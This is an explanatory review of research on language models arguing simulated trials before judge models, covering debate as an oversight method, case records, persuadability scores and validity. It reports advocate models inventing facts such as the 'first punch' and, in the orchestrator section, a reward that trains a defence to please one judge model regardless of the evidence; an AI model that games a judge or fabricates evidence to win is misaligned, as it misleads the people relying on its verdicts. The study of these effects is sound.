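# Simulated courtroom debates between language models as a test of persuasion

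## What a simulated courtroom is and what it might show

A simulated courtroom is an experiment in which language models (AI systems that read and write text, such as GPT, Claude or Gemini) argue the two sides of a legal case before another language model, which gives the verdict. Researchers use these trials mainly to study persuasion and to give lawyers practice. Some also use them to estimate how a real court would decide.

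*Strategic Persuasion with Trait-Conditioned Multi-Agent Systems for Iterative Legal Argumentation* (Siedler, 2026) includes extracts from a short example, State v. John Doe. Doe is charged with assault after an altercation at work and claims self-defence. The case file contains a summary of these facts, three items of evidence (testimony from co-workers, security camera footage and a medical report on the victim's injuries) and two legal issues, assault and self-defence. Siedler instructed the prosecution to be charismatic, folksy and moralistic, and the defence to be charismatic, folksy and pedantic. The prosecution opens by saying that Doe followed his co-worker after an exchange of words and "threw the first punch". The defence answers that Doe is "a hard-working fella" who was backed into a corner and acted only to protect himself. The verdict is not guilty, with a confidence of 0.65.

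Nearly every study of simulated courtrooms uses the same parts. The case record is the written facts, evidence and legal issues that both sides argue over. An advocate is a model instructed to argue one side. A round is one exchange in which each side argues and answers the other. The judge model reads the arguments and gives the verdict. In Siedler's Strategic Courtroom Framework, the judge model rules on summaries that each side writes of its own arguments.

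The extracts also show how much such a trial can leave out. Siedler listed the camera footage without describing its contents, so the first punch is the prosecution's invention, and nobody in the trial could check it. There is also no jury, although the defence addresses the "ladies and gentlemen of the jury".

### Where the method comes from

The idea of having AI systems argue before a judge comes from research on AI safety. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed it as a way to supervise systems whose work is too difficult for a person to check directly. Two agents see a question, each states an answer, they take turns making short statements, and a human judge picks the winner. In the paper's example, the question is where to go on holiday. One agent proposes Alaska and the other Bali, and Bali looks better until the first agent points out that the traveller's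 passport will not arrive in time. The other agent can reply that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge only has to follow this line of argument and can ignore everything else about Alaska and Bali.

The scheme depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie, which Irving and colleagues thought should be tested by experiment. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) is one of the later tests with people. Irving and colleagues also noted that, unlike in legal argument, their debaters choose what to argue for and may both defend the same answer. Doe's prosecutor must argue for conviction whatever is in the record, so the hope that honesty will be the winning strategy does not carry over to a courtroom where the researcher assigns the sides. Irving and colleagues still thought courts were a useful analogy because lawyers and expert witnesses explain technical matters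 to judges and juries who lack that knowledge.

A separate line of work grew out of legal technology. *Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2023) sketched a court with agents for the judge, jury, attorneys, witnesses and clerk, and advised caution about any outcome it produced. *AgentsCourt* (He, Cao and colleagues, 2024) presented a working system for judgment prediction, which means forecasting a court's decision from the facts of the case. Plaintiff and defendant agents argue, an assistant looks up precedents and statutes, and a judge model drafts a judgment and then revises it. The test material was 420 Chinese judgment documents from criminal, civil and administrative cases. *AgentCourt* (Chen, Fan and colleagues, 2024) used simulated trials as practice for lawyer agents running on GPT-4o-mini, a small and now outdated model. The agents argued 1,000 civil cases in seven days and stored statutes,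 tactics and precedents from each case for use in later ones.

Another motive for simulating courtrooms was human legal education. In *Chinese Court Simulation with LLM-Based Agent System*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) observed that mock trials need expert tutors, a venue and a lot of time, and that no two run alike. Their system, SimCourt, follows a Chinese criminal trial through five stages, from the opening formalities to the defendant's final statement and the judgment, with a judge, prosecutor, defence attorney, defendant and stenographer. In *AI-Assisted Moot Courts* (2026), models play individual US Supreme Court justices and put hard questions to the person arguing. *LLM Agents in Law* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists other systems, including a model of judicial deliberation in India and a simulator that looks for harmful tactics allowed by the rules of procedure.

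Siedler borrows the setting of these court simulations for his framework but uses it to study persuasion. A language model wrote the ten synthetic cases, and Siedler checked them by hand. He presents them as controlled task environments, not as "substitutes for real court proceedings".

### Running the same trial again

The main attraction of a simulated trial is that researchers can repeat it. A real defendant normally stands trial once, before people who cannot forget what they have heard. In a simulation, the researcher can rerun the trial with one thing changed and the record, procedure and judge model held fixed. Siedler ran more than 7,000 trials this way, varying the advocates' personalities, the number of rounds and the underlying model. In *Civil Court Simulation with Large Language Models*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) kept the case materials and the stages of the trial the same.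 They changed the order of the evidence in some runs, strengthened one party's advocate in others, and in others put the judge model under pressure from public opinion.

In *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?*, Wu (2026) had each simulated juror decide a case with and without the defendant's statement, and with defendants of different backgrounds, for a total of 432,000 decisions from 20 models. This comparison is much harder to make with people, because a juror who has heard the statement cannot then judge the case as if they hadn't. An experimenter has to compare different groups of jurors and allow for the differences between them.

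Repeating trials of the same invented cases gives a firmer estimate of how a model reacts to those case records, but it doesn't show how the model would react to a new one. A large total, such as seven thousand trials of ten cases, can hide this limit.

### Reliability, validity and ground truth

Reliability is whether repeating the same trial gives the same verdict. To check this, Siedler had three fresh runs of the judge model decide a random subset of the trials again, and found agreement above 85 per cent. Validity is whether the verdict measures what the researcher says it measures. Verdicts can be reliable without being valid. For example, a judge model that acquitted every defendant would be perfectly reliable, but its verdicts would carry no information about the cases.

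*A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) measures the difference for models that grade text. A valid judge must keep its verdict when an edit leaves the substance alone, and change it when a small edit alters the substance. When the judges in the study were set to a similar level of steadiness, they scored 0.945 for keeping their verdicts when they should and only 0.319 for responding to changes in substance. The test could be adapted to Doe's case by rewording a co-worker's testimony, which should make no difference, and by changing it so that the victim strikes first, which should make a large difference.

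Researchers often don't check whether their tests are valid. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing language models. They found that 53.4 per cent came with evidence that the test measured what it was meant to measure, and only 16 per cent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

Ground truth is an independently known right answer that a researcher can check a verdict against. John Doe's case has none, since no fight took place and nothing in the record settles who struck first. In a real case, ground truth could mean either what happened or what the court decided, and these can differ. For example, a court that acquits a guilty person because the prosecution failed to prove its case has decided correctly by its own rules. Some legal questions have no agreed answer. Suttle and Lillis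 (2026) deliberately chose such questions for *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, using 15 appeals from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland in which at least one judge had dissented. They reasoned that if competent judges disagreed, there was no uncontroversial answer to mark a model against.

### Three kinds of claim

Studies of simulated trials are used to support claims about the models tested, about persuasion in general, and about courts. Evidence for one of these claims may do little to support another. *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (2025) recommends that researchers who simulate social life state the conditions under which a conclusion holds and how far it extends. This recommendation is quite relevant to simulated trials because courtroom vocabulary makes a narrow result sound broad.

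Some claims are about the models themselves, such as "this judge model favours that advocate". Suttle and Lillis give a judge model arguments from stronger and weaker advocates and measure how far its answers depend on who argued, which they call persuadability. They want some persuadability, because a judge who cannot be moved gives nobody a fair hearing, but not so much that the judge follows the better speaker every time instead of deciding the case. Claims about the models require no ground truth, but they do require repeated runs, enough different cases that one odd record cannot produce the result, and trials in both orders of presentation, in case the judge model prefers whichever side it reads first. The claims also hold only for the versions tested. Siedler's findings concern DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and developers have since released stronger models.

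Siedler also concludes that teams of advocates with complementary traits do better than uniform ones. This result comes from only two language models, and it may not apply to human advocates. In each experiment one model played every part, including the judge, and Siedler notes that such a judge may favour language like its own. To test whether the conclusion holds more widely, a researcher would need judge models unrelated to the advocates, many more cases, and human listeners.

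Wu's results show why one or two judge models are too few. When Gemini 3 Flash played the jurors, hearing the defendant's statement lowered the average verdict by about half a point on a severity scale from 0 to 15. When Qwen3 played them, the statement raised the average by slightly more than half a point. Someone who had tested only one of these models would have concluded either that making a statement helps defendants or that it hurts them, depending on the model.

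Findings about models need separate evidence before they can be applied to people. According to *Validated Behavioral Hypotheses as a Lens for Evaluating Participant Simulation* (2026), simulations that put models in human roles assume that the models behave like the people they stand for, and there is growing evidence that current models fall short of this. The paper proposes testing whether models reproduce, under matching conditions, effects that psychologists have found in people and that independent follow-up studies support.

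A claim about what a court would do, such as "a court would acquit this defendant", is a forecast, and only real outcomes can test it. Zhang and colleagues compared SimCourt's prison terms, probation decisions and fines with those that courts had imposed in 200 criminal cases. Such a comparison is a valid test only if the model was not trained on the outcomes. To reduce the risk that the judgments were in the training data, a study by He and colleagues drew most of its cases from after April 2023, the official training cutoff of the GPT models it used.

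The case record can also reveal the outcome. Wu objects that the debates in *AgentsCourt* start from judgment documents, which judges write after deciding the case. The facts in these documents are already settled against the losing side, so the simulated defendants have little to contest and express remorse round after round. SimCourt instead starts from the defendant's details, the indictment and the evidence, all of which exist before a trial.

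A model that applies the law well may still be bad at predicting what judges will do. In *Judge AI* (2026), OpenAI's GPT decided appeals against conviction by following precedent, and whether the defendant was sympathetic had almost no effect on its decisions. Its decisions resembled those of law students more than those of the human judges, who applied the law less consistently. That consistency is encouraging for anyone who wants the law applied evenly, but it is a source of error in predicting how a particular judge will rule.

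### What a text-only trial leaves out

Most simulated trials consist only of text, so they leave out much of a real trial. This may matter little to a study of what persuades a particular judge model, but a forecast of a real verdict may miss whatever would have decided it.

The simulated trial most obviously lacks live witnesses. The testimony of Doe's co-workers, for example, is one line in a list. Wu points out that body language and facial expression, which text cannot convey, may strengthen the effect of emotion and remorse on a jury.

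Simulated courtrooms usually leave out cross-examination too, although the standard legal account of a fair hearing that Suttle and Lillis cite includes the right to question opposing witnesses. Doe's lawyer could not ask the co-workers whether they saw how the fight began. SimCourt restores part of cross-examination by having its prosecutor and defence attorney question the defendant and challenge each other's evidence. But because a language model writes the defendant's answers, the questioning can expose a contradiction in the record and cannot uncover a fact missing from it.

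Rules of evidence limit what a real court may consider, and opposing lawyers enforce them by objecting. In Doe's trial, nobody could object to the mention of the first punch, and the framework has no step for the judge model to strike it out.

Siedler's prompt specifies a "fair, ethical" judge and brevity, but no standard of proof. In a criminal trial under common law, the prosecution must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, so a court that thinks the defendant is probably guilty may still have to acquit. Without a stated standard, the figure of 0.65 is hard to interpret. It could mean that Doe is probably innocent or that the prosecution probably failed to prove its case, which a court treats as different findings. The framework also uses the same two verdicts for civil cases. A software developer in a contract dispute is found guilty or not guilty, whereas a real court would decide on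 liability and damages.

In most American criminal trials, a jury of twelve people without legal training discusses the evidence and must agree on a verdict. If they cannot, the judge declares a mistrial and the prosecution may try again. Siedler's trials end with a single judge model deciding alone, so there is no further persuasion after the advocates finish. Wu simulates twelve jurors for each case but collects their decisions separately, with no discussion.

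## How to build the trial

Anyone who builds a simulated trial has to decide what goes into the case record, how the advocates argue, what the judge model reads and what kind of verdict it returns. The Strategic Courtroom Framework is a convenient main example because Siedler published its cases, prompts and order of steps.

### The contents of a case record

Siedler stores each case as a name, a summary, a list of evidence and a list of legal issues. The two-sentence summary of State v. Rita Holmes describes a shoplifting charge and Holmes's claim that the incident was accidental. The evidence is store camera footage, a receipt showing unpaid items and a statement from a store clerk. The issues are theft and intent to steal. The other nine cases are about as short, each with three items of evidence and two or three issues.

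Records this short are easy to alter. A researcher can remove the receipt, run the trial again and see whether the verdict changes. But the advocates have to make up most of the detail. If the prosecutor says in one trial that Holmes hid a scarf in her bag, and in the next that she walked out holding it, the trials differ in their facts as well as their arguments, and either could explain a difference in the verdicts.

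A fuller record reduces this problem, especially if someone checks the arguments against it. Jeong and Lee (2026), in *OBJECTION! Lawyer Agents Mitigate Guilty Bias in Legal Judgment Prediction*, asked a panel of criminal investigators to rate a defence model's arguments in 50 Korean cases. The panel marked down any claim it could not trace to the facts supplied. The arguments scored 4.86 out of 5 on this criterion, which suggests a model can stay close to the record when the record is detailed enough.

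### Where the cases come from

A language model can invent the cases, as one did for Siedler. *ASP2LJ* (2025) describes a more selective procedure. GPT-4o received several randomly chosen Chinese statutes and wrote a case around them, with the facts, the plaintiff's claims and the defendant's reply, but no judgment. The researchers discarded cases that GPT-4o classified as too simple or abnormal, so that both sides would have something to argue, and three law students checked the cases for errors. Invented cases have no real outcome to give away, but they contain only the disputes that a language model generates. Selecting debatable cases also makes close contests more common than they are in court, and advocacy probably matters most in those.

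An experimental case file keeps most facts fixed and varies one part. For JuryBench, Wu combined controversial criminal cases with controlled defendant backgrounds and emotional statements. This kind of design makes it easy to see what caused a change in the verdict, but only for the parts the researcher chose to vary.

Survey data can supply case records too. *AgenticSimLaw* (Chun, Elkins and Lee, 2026) uses 1,412 records from a long-running survey of young Americans. Each record lists 27 facts in the form "sex is male", and the advocates argue over whether police arrested the person again within three years. The survey provides the ground truth. But the prosecutor and defence argue about a forecast, and nobody has to prove that the person committed a particular crime.

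Suttle and Lillis took their records from appeals that had split the judges, so each side had a position that persuaded at least one judge. For the English, Welsh and Irish cases, they gave OpenAI's o1 model the full text of every opinion, including the dissents. The model wrote three paragraphs of facts and two on the main legal arguments. The American summaries came from a dataset that other researchers had made in the same way.

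Suttle and Lillis also had the advocates write some arguments with access to the two paragraphs of real legal argument, and others without. Seeing the real arguments should help a weak advocate catch up if it loses because it misses good points, but not if it loses because of how it writes. These cases suit a study of legal argument better than a study of disputed evidence, because the advocates receive the facts as settled.

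### Why finished judgments are slanted

Judgments are plentiful and each comes with a real outcome, but a judge writes the judgment after reaching a decision and selects the facts that explain it. If a court convicted John Doe, its judgment would probably state as a fact that he followed his co-worker and struck first. A defence advocate given this judgment as the case record could not argue self-defence without contradicting it. In the indictment, the first punch would still be an allegation that the defence could dispute.

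Jeong and Lee argue that criminal judgments are also slanted because their fact sections follow the prosecution's account even when the court acquits. They tested language models on 3,412 real judgments from South Korea. Their main measure was the false guilty rate, the share of acquitted defendants whom the model finds guilty. Qwen-2.5-7B, a small model, had a false guilty rate of 84.49 per cent when prompted to work through the elements of the offence step by step.

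That figure does not prove that the text was the cause. The same model also convicted about 90 per cent of the defendants whom courts had found guilty, so it may convict almost anyone. To separate the two explanations, a researcher could rewrite the facts in neutral terms and run the test again.

Jeong and Lee tried to correct this by having the model also play a defence lawyer, who objected at each stage of the reasoning. With Qwen, this cut the false guilty rate to 16.69 per cent, but the share of guilty defendants the model acquitted rose from 9.99 to 31.29 per cent. With Llama-3.1-8B, another small model, adding the lawyer raised the false guilty rate from 36.73 to 46.39 per cent. Adding a defence lawyer therefore does not reliably correct a slanted record.

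Finished judgments can also reveal the verdict. *Promises and pitfalls of artificial intelligence for legal applications* (2024) cites a review of papers that claimed to predict court judgments. The review found that the vast majority had not really attempted this. In many of the papers, the researchers had given their systems judgment text that contained the verdict.

A language model told to leave the outcome out of a case summary can still reveal it. In *Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction*, Watson, Ribeiro de Faria and colleagues (2026) studied 33,158 claims from UK Employment Tribunal decisions, using short summaries of the facts written by a language model that had been told to exclude the outcome. Human experts checked 1,128 of the claims, and in 289 of them at least one expert found wording that revealed who had won.

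The researchers then picked 200 three-word phrases that seemed to reveal the result, such as "claimant failed to", and trained a simple classifier on these alone. It scored 56.07 out of 100 on a measure that averages performance over the possible outcomes. A classifier trained on all 5,000 phrases scored 62.27, and legal experts who read the same summaries scored about 51. When the classifier was retrained without the 200 phrases, it still scored 61.62, so most of the useful information was elsewhere in the text. Some of that information may also reveal the result in subtler ways, since the two lawyers who reviewed a sample of the phrases agreed on only 73 per cent of them.

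Tone can also reveal the outcome. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) measures how well the framing of the facts alone predicts a court's ruling, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Framing scored up to 0.718 on findings that judges wrote after a trial, and at most 0.573 on complaints that plaintiffs wrote. Cases that reach trial differ from cases at an earlier stage, so authorship may not explain the whole gap.

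Watson and colleagues note that researchers can rarely obtain documents from before the decision, so builders of court simulations often reconstruct them. For AgentCourt, Chen and colleagues collected 10,000 published Chinese civil judgments, kept the 1,389 that reported both the plaintiff's claims and the defendant's answer, and narrowed these to 1,000 varied cases. A language model then wrote anonymised case texts from them. For SimCourt's 200 prediction cases, Zhang and colleagues had a model extract the pre-trial materials from finished case documents, and a legal expert refined the details. Reconstruction gives the defence something to dispute again, but it cannot recover evidence that the judge never mentioned.

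*Legal Fact Prediction* (2024) describes another approach, in which a model predicts the facts from the parties' evidence before it predicts the judgment. Prediction was harder when the defendant had submitted evidence, as one would expect if the facts in finished judgments normally don't show the model what was disputed.

### Choosing the advocates

Siedler gives each advocate one or more of nine character traits, which he sorts into four groups. The ideas behind the groups come from Aristotle, but he uses them only to organise the traits.

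| Group | Trait | Intended behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Rhetoricians | Charismatic | Appeals to emotion and builds rapport |
| | Folksy | Talks like one of the jurors to gain their trust |
| | Moralistic | Presents the case as a question of right and wrong |
| Technicians | Pedantic | Insists on the letter of the law |
| | Quantitative | Relies on logic and data |
| Gladiators | Tenacious | Keeps pressing a difficult argument |
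| | Provocative | Stirs up conflict to gain an advantage |
| Diplomats | Transparent | Presents the case exactly as it is |
| | Methodical | Explains a complicated chain of events in order |

The prompt is a few sentences long. It gives the advocate's traits and role, with instructions to "adopt a tone that reflects your personality" and "be super concise". Each trait in Siedler's published template is just an adjective, so what a folksy or quantitative lawyer would say is left to the model. Doe's case record contains no figures, so a quantitative advocate must either invent some or do without. Results for "quantitative" advocates therefore reflect how a particular model responds to that word.

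A side can have a single advocate or a team of up to three, whose members take turns. Nine traits give 84 teams of three, or 504 if the order of the members matters. Pairing every defence team with every prosecution team would take 84 × 84 = 7,056 trials for one case and 70,560 for all ten, before any repeats. A researcher who can't run that many has to sample the pairings or use fewer traits. Larger teams also make it harder to tell which member deserves the credit, since an argument may succeed only because of what a teammate said before it.

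### How many rounds

Siedler's trials begin with an opening statement from each side. In each round, the advocates argue the legal issues one by one. The prosecution goes first on each issue, with the defence's previous argument in its prompt, and the defence then replies. Three rounds produce twelve arguments in Doe's case, which has two issues, and eighteen in a case with three.

With several rounds, each side can expose the other's mistakes. More rounds also seem to make verdicts steadier. Siedler reports that 23 per cent of verdicts changed on a second run with one round, against 8 per cent with three. He found that the gains levelled off beyond five rounds, while repetition increased. But a steadier verdict is not necessarily a better one, since a judge model might settle on a false claim because it has read it several times. Longer debates also cost more and give the advocates more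 chances to invent facts.

Extra rounds do not remove the advantage of speaking last. *Legal Fact Prediction* reports that predictions favoured the party whose evidence came last, and in Siedler's exchanges the defence always replies to the prosecution. Both studies may therefore have an order effect, which is a change of verdict caused only by which side goes first.

Suttle and Lillis ran trials without rounds. Their four advocate models wrote 1,200 arguments in advance, and each trial paired two opposing arguments in random order. This let the researchers replace one side's argument while keeping the other side's word for word. In a debate with replies, changing the prosecutor also changes the defence's response. The drawback of their design is that neither side answers the other, so only the judge model can catch a false claim.

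### What the judge model reads

Siedler's judge model rules on summaries, so it has little to read however long the debate was. Writing the summary also gives each side a last chance to improve its case. A defence that made a damaging admission in the second round can leave the admission out of its summary, and the judge will see it only if the prosecution's summary mentions it.

Summaries also make it less clear what the experiment measures. An advocate's folksy manner may disappear when a model condenses the arguments, or a side may win because it summarises well. Suttle and Lillis avoid this by showing the judge model both arguments in full.

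Longer simulations need a way to shorten the record. In SimCourt, the agents keep a detailed record of the current stage and summaries of the earlier ones. When Zhang and colleagues removed this memory, the average error in the predicted fines rose from 0.770 to 1.044 times the real fine, while the error in prison terms barely changed. In their simulation of civil trials, Chen and colleagues also found that the quality of the agents' memory substantially affected the result.

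Testing the effect of summaries takes fairly little compute if the researcher saves the debates and has the judge model decide each one twice, once from the summaries and once from the full transcript. Any consistent difference between the two sets of verdicts would come from the summaries.

### The judge's instructions and verdict

The judge model in Siedler's framework receives the same prompt template as the advocates, with the role changed to judge and the traits changed to "fair, ethical". The template even allows the judge to contribute by "providing arguments, responses, or decisions". Siedler writes that the two traits instruct the model to weigh the evidence impartially and ignore rhetorical style. But the prompt does not include those instructions, so the model has to infer them from two adjectives. A safer prompt would state what the judge should decide, what it may rely on and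 how strong the proof must be.

The judge returns "guilty" or "not guilty", with a confidence between 0 and 1. These verdicts suit a prosecution, but six of the ten cases are civil disputes, including a medical malpractice claim and an eviction. The word "guilty" may lead the model to apply the stricter standard of proof used in criminal trials. This would favour defendants in the civil cases, where a claimant usually has to show only that the claim is more likely true than not.

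Suttle and Lillis asked their judge models to name the party that should win, which works for both kinds of case. The researchers had to discard only 35 of about 24,000 trials for unclear answers. They noticed that a model's verdict occasionally contradicted the reasoning before it. Checking a sample of verdicts against the reasoning would show how common this is.

The judge's confidence needs checking too. Chun and colleagues found that the confidence their models reported did not correspond to how often they were right. A verdict with a confidence of 0.9 may therefore be no more accurate than one with 0.6, and weighting verdicts by confidence may only add noise.

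### A judge that records its belief

In *AgenticSimLaw*, the judge model keeps a private log during the trial, because a single verdict at the end does not show which part of the debate mattered. The trial has seven turns: an opening, a rebuttal and a closing from each side, followed by the verdict. Each advocate plans its strategy privately before it speaks. The judge records its current prediction, confidence and reasons after the openings, after the rebuttals and again before the verdict. If the prediction changes between the first and second entries, the rebuttals probably contributed to the change.

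Keeping the log may affect the result, since a model that has written down a prediction may be less likely to change it. Running some trials without the log would show whether this happens. Chun and colleagues also warn that the reasoning in the transcripts, though plausible, may not be what produced the verdict.

One study ran 100 trials with each of 16 small models to predict whether people would be arrested again, and compared the results with those of simple prompts. The debates did not improve accuracy. The best model in a debate was right 76 per cent of the time, against 77 per cent for the best model with a simple prompt. Neither result is impressive, because always predicting no new arrest would have been right about 72 per cent of the time.

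The debates made the models' results more alike. The standard deviation across models in F1 score, which falls when a model misses people who were arrested again, was 0.04 with debates and 0.08 with the simplest prompts. This does not show that the debates give reliable results, which would require repeating the same trial. The comparison is also imperfect because the researchers allowed more randomness in the models' output during the debates.

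Each debate used about 9,100 tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes), 11 to 14 times as many as a single prompt that asks for step-by-step reasoning. The extra tokens aren't worth using just to get a prediction, but the log may justify them for someone studying persuasion. The debates used small models such as Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1, and developers have since released much stronger ones.

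### One model for every role, or several

Using one model for every role, as Siedler does, is simple and ensures that neither side has a more capable model. If the folksy team beats the pedantic one, their different traits are a more likely explanation than a difference in ability.

A judge model may favour text written by itself or by a similar model, a tendency called self-preference. It may also miss errors that it would make as an advocate. When Siedler replaces DeepSeek-R1 with Gemini 2.5 Pro, both the advocates and the judge change. If charismatic advocates then do better, the reason could be that Gemini writes better charismatic speeches or that it is more easily persuaded by them.

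Roles played by the same model can still disagree. In one test, Jeong and Lee replaced their defence lawyer with a critic that had no instruction to defend anyone, while the same model continued to act as judge. The false guilty rate was 56.40 per cent with the critic and 23.20 per cent with the lawyer. A clear instruction to take one side can evidently make a model challenge its own first judgment.

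Separate models make it easier to find the cause of a result. Suttle and Lillis gave the same arguments from four advocate models to all 20 judge set-ups. Three of the advocate models also served as judges, so some judges ruled on their own model's writing, but the others provide a comparison. The main drawback is the number of trials. Three advocate models and three judge models give 27 combinations for every case, or 54 if each runs in both orders. A compromise that needs fewer trials is to use one model for both advocates and an unrelated one for the judge.

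### Advocates that learn from earlier trials

A researcher can also let the advocates improve with practice. In AgentCourt, the lawyers reflect on each trial after the verdict and add to their notes on statutes, tactics and precedents, which they consult in later trials. They switch between representing plaintiffs and defendants and also take notes on their opponents' tactics.

Chen and colleagues tested the result with 124 multiple-choice questions about what to say at a given point in a trial. GPT-4o-mini answered 65 correctly without notes and 80 with notes from 1,000 trials. It answered 72 correctly when it could search a database of cases but had not practised. The larger GPT-4o answered 82 correctly. GPT-4o-mini had drafted the questions, but senior lawyers then revised them.

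In a separate comparison, lawyers preferred the professional knowledge of the version with 1,000 trials to that of a version with 200 trials 80 per cent of the time. They preferred it to that of a version with 500 trials only 52.5 per cent of the time, so most of the benefit seems to come from the first 500 trials. These tests measure the quality of the simulated lawyers' answers and do not show that the simulated court reaches better verdicts.

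Advocates that learn from past trials are less convenient for experiments on persuasion. Their notes change over time, so a lawyer's tenth and nine-hundredth trials are not repeats of each other. A mistaken citation may also enter the notes and reappear in later cases. The simplest precaution is to stop the learning before the experiment and use the same notes in every trial.

*ASP2LJ* trains its lawyers using scores from GPT-4o, which gives each argument up to five points for its use of law, its logic and its depth of analysis. The lawyer revises the argument in response, and the researchers then train the model to prefer its highest-scoring arguments to its lowest-scoring ones. Lawyers trained this way learn to make arguments that GPT-4o scores highly, which may not be the arguments that win cases.

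Siedler's orchestrator learns directly from verdicts. It is a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, that reads the case record and the prosecution's traits and chooses three traits for the defence. It may invent traits that are not among the original nine. The prosecution's traits are a random selection from the nine, and DeepSeek-R1 plays every part in the trial. If *c* is the judge's confidence, the orchestrator receives this reward:

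- +*c* for a verdict of not guilty
- −*c* for a verdict of guilty

Doe's acquittal with a confidence of 0.65 would give a reward of 0.65, while a conviction with a confidence of 0.9 would give −0.9. After each trial, a standard training method called REINFORCE makes the orchestrator more likely to repeat choices that led to a high reward and less likely to repeat those that led to a low one. Siedler trained the orchestrator for 500 trials. It produced traits such as "measured-skeptic" and "calm-analyst", though it sometimes gave vague ones such as "smart" or reused the same few.

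The reward depends on the judge's confidence as well as on winning. Suppose two sets of traits each win half their trials. With the first set, the judge's confidence is 0.9 in acquittals and 0.6 in convictions, so the average reward is 0.5 × 0.9 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.15. With the second, these figures are reversed and the average is −0.15, so training favours the first set.

This reward trains the defence to please one judge model, because it depends only on that model's verdict. An acquittal earns the same reward even if the evidence shows that the defendant is guilty. If a certain tone makes DeepSeek-R1 more likely to acquit, the orchestrator will tend to learn to use it, whether or not that tone would persuade anyone else. The traits also only have to work when DeepSeek-R1 writes the speeches. To find out whether the orchestrator has learned anything more general about persuasion, a researcher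 would have to stop its training and test its choices on new cases, with other models and people as judges.

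## Measuring how far the advocates move the verdict

Siedler's orchestrator can earn a higher reward only if the judge model's verdicts depend on who is arguing. Suttle and Lillis measured that dependence for 20 judge set-ups, using the same bank of 1,200 written arguments for each.

A low persuadability score is not good in itself, because a judge should be open to argument without simply following the better speaker. Suttle and Lillis quote the legal philosopher Amalia Amaya, who wants judges to avoid both "floppiness and fleetingness" and "rigidity and stubbornness". Openness is fair to the parties, and a judge who has heard both of them is more likely to get the answer right.

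### Split appeals as hard questions

A competent judge should reach the same verdict on an easy legal question no matter who argues it. Suttle and Lillis chose their 15 split appeals because a test made of easy questions would make most competent judges look immovable.

The method comes from Blair-Stanek and Van Durme's *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (2025). They collected 500 decisions of the US federal Courts of Appeals in which one judge had dissented, usually from a panel of three. They left out short judgments, which tend to be decided on procedure, and long ones, which are difficult to summarise in five paragraphs. They told the model summarising the cases to change the parties' names, present both sides' arguments with equal strength and not hint at who had won. Suttle and Lillis drew five American cases at random from this collection. They added the five most recent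 split decisions of the Irish Supreme Court and the five most recent before October 2025 from the Court of Appeal of England and Wales.

These questions do seem to be hard for models. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme put each of the 500 questions to three models 20 times in identical words, with the randomness of the output set as low as possible. Claude 3.5 named different winners on different runs for 10.6 per cent of the questions, GPT-4o for 43.0 per cent and Gemini 1.5 for 50.4 per cent. A legal expert who reviewed some of the contradictory answers found no unsound analysis in them, only differences in the weight given to the same considerations. All three models are now old, but the result still matters for experimental design because the verdict on a hard question can change even when the advocates haven't. A researcher therefore needs many trials before attributing a change in the verdict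 to an advocate.

A dissent is an imperfect sign that a case was hard. Judges can disagree even when one side has better arguments, and a unanimous court may have found its question just as difficult. The instruction to give both sides equal strength also makes the summaries more balanced than the original disputes. The results therefore apply to close cases, and the choice of advocate probably matters less in ordinary ones.

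### The advocates and the judges

The four advocates were GPT-4o, GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Suttle and Lillis wanted a mix of strong and weak advocates, and preliminary tests had suggested that these four differed in strength. The prompt asked for the strongest argument for a named party in no more than 300 words, and required the advocate to be honest and faithful to the facts. For each side of each case, each advocate wrote five arguments when given only the facts and the central legal question, and five when also given the real legal arguments. Across the 15 cases, each advocate wrote 300 arguments.

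In each trial, the two arguments came from different advocates, and the judge model had to decide as a court in that country would. The judges ranged from GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 to small models such as Qwen3-8B, and most models appeared twice, once with more reasoning before the answer and once with less. Developers have since released stronger models.

Each judge ruled on about 600 pairings of each kind of argument. All 20 judges received the same pairings, so differences between their scores cannot be due to some judges getting easier cases. But it also means that their agreement does not amount to 20 independent confirmations, because an unusually good argument in the bank would have influenced all of them.

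### From wins to a persuadability score

Researchers usually measure persuasion by asking for an opinion, presenting an argument and asking again. Suttle (2026) explains in *Judge Dread?* that this method does not suit a court, because two parties try to persuade the judge of opposite conclusions and the judge has no prior opinion from which to measure a change.

Suttle and Lillis looked instead at whether some advocates win more often than others. Each advocate appears on either side of each case at random, so over many trials no advocate gets the better side more often than its opponents. If only the merits of the case affected the verdict, every advocate would win about half its trials.

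Suppose two advocates meet in *n* trials, and one wins *m*₁ of them and the other *m*₂. The first advocate's win rate is *m*₁/*n*, which differs from one half by *m*₁/*n* − 1/2. Since *n* = *m*₁ + *m*₂, this difference equals (*m*₁ − *m*₂)/2*n*. Ignoring the sign, so that it does not matter which advocate is stronger, gives the pairwise persuadability of the judge:

*p*₂ = |*m*₁ − *m*₂| / 2*n*

The score is 0 if the two advocates win equally often and 0.5 if one of them wins every time. One of Claude Sonnet 4.5's scores as a judge is 0.25, which corresponds to 87 wins against 29 in 116 trials, since (87 − 29) / (2 × 116) = 0.25. Adding 0.5 to the score gives the stronger advocate's win rate, which is 75 per cent in this case.

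Doubling the score gives the average change in a party's chance of winning if it exchanged advocates with the other side. In this example, a party wins 75 per cent of the time on average with the stronger advocate and 25 per cent with the weaker one, a difference of 50 percentage points.

Four advocates make six pairs. To get a judge's population persuadability, Suttle and Lillis add up the differences in wins for all six pairs and divide by twice the total number of trials. The result is the average of the six pairwise scores, weighted by how often each pair met. They also report each judge's highest pairwise score, which usually comes from GPT-5.1 against GPT-4o.

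All these scores depend on the choice of advocates. If the four had been equally good, even a very impressionable judge would have scored close to zero. The scores can rank the judges within this study, but they cannot be compared with scores from a study that used other advocates. The same wins and losses could also give each advocate a chess-style Elo rating, but that would describe the advocates rather than the judges.

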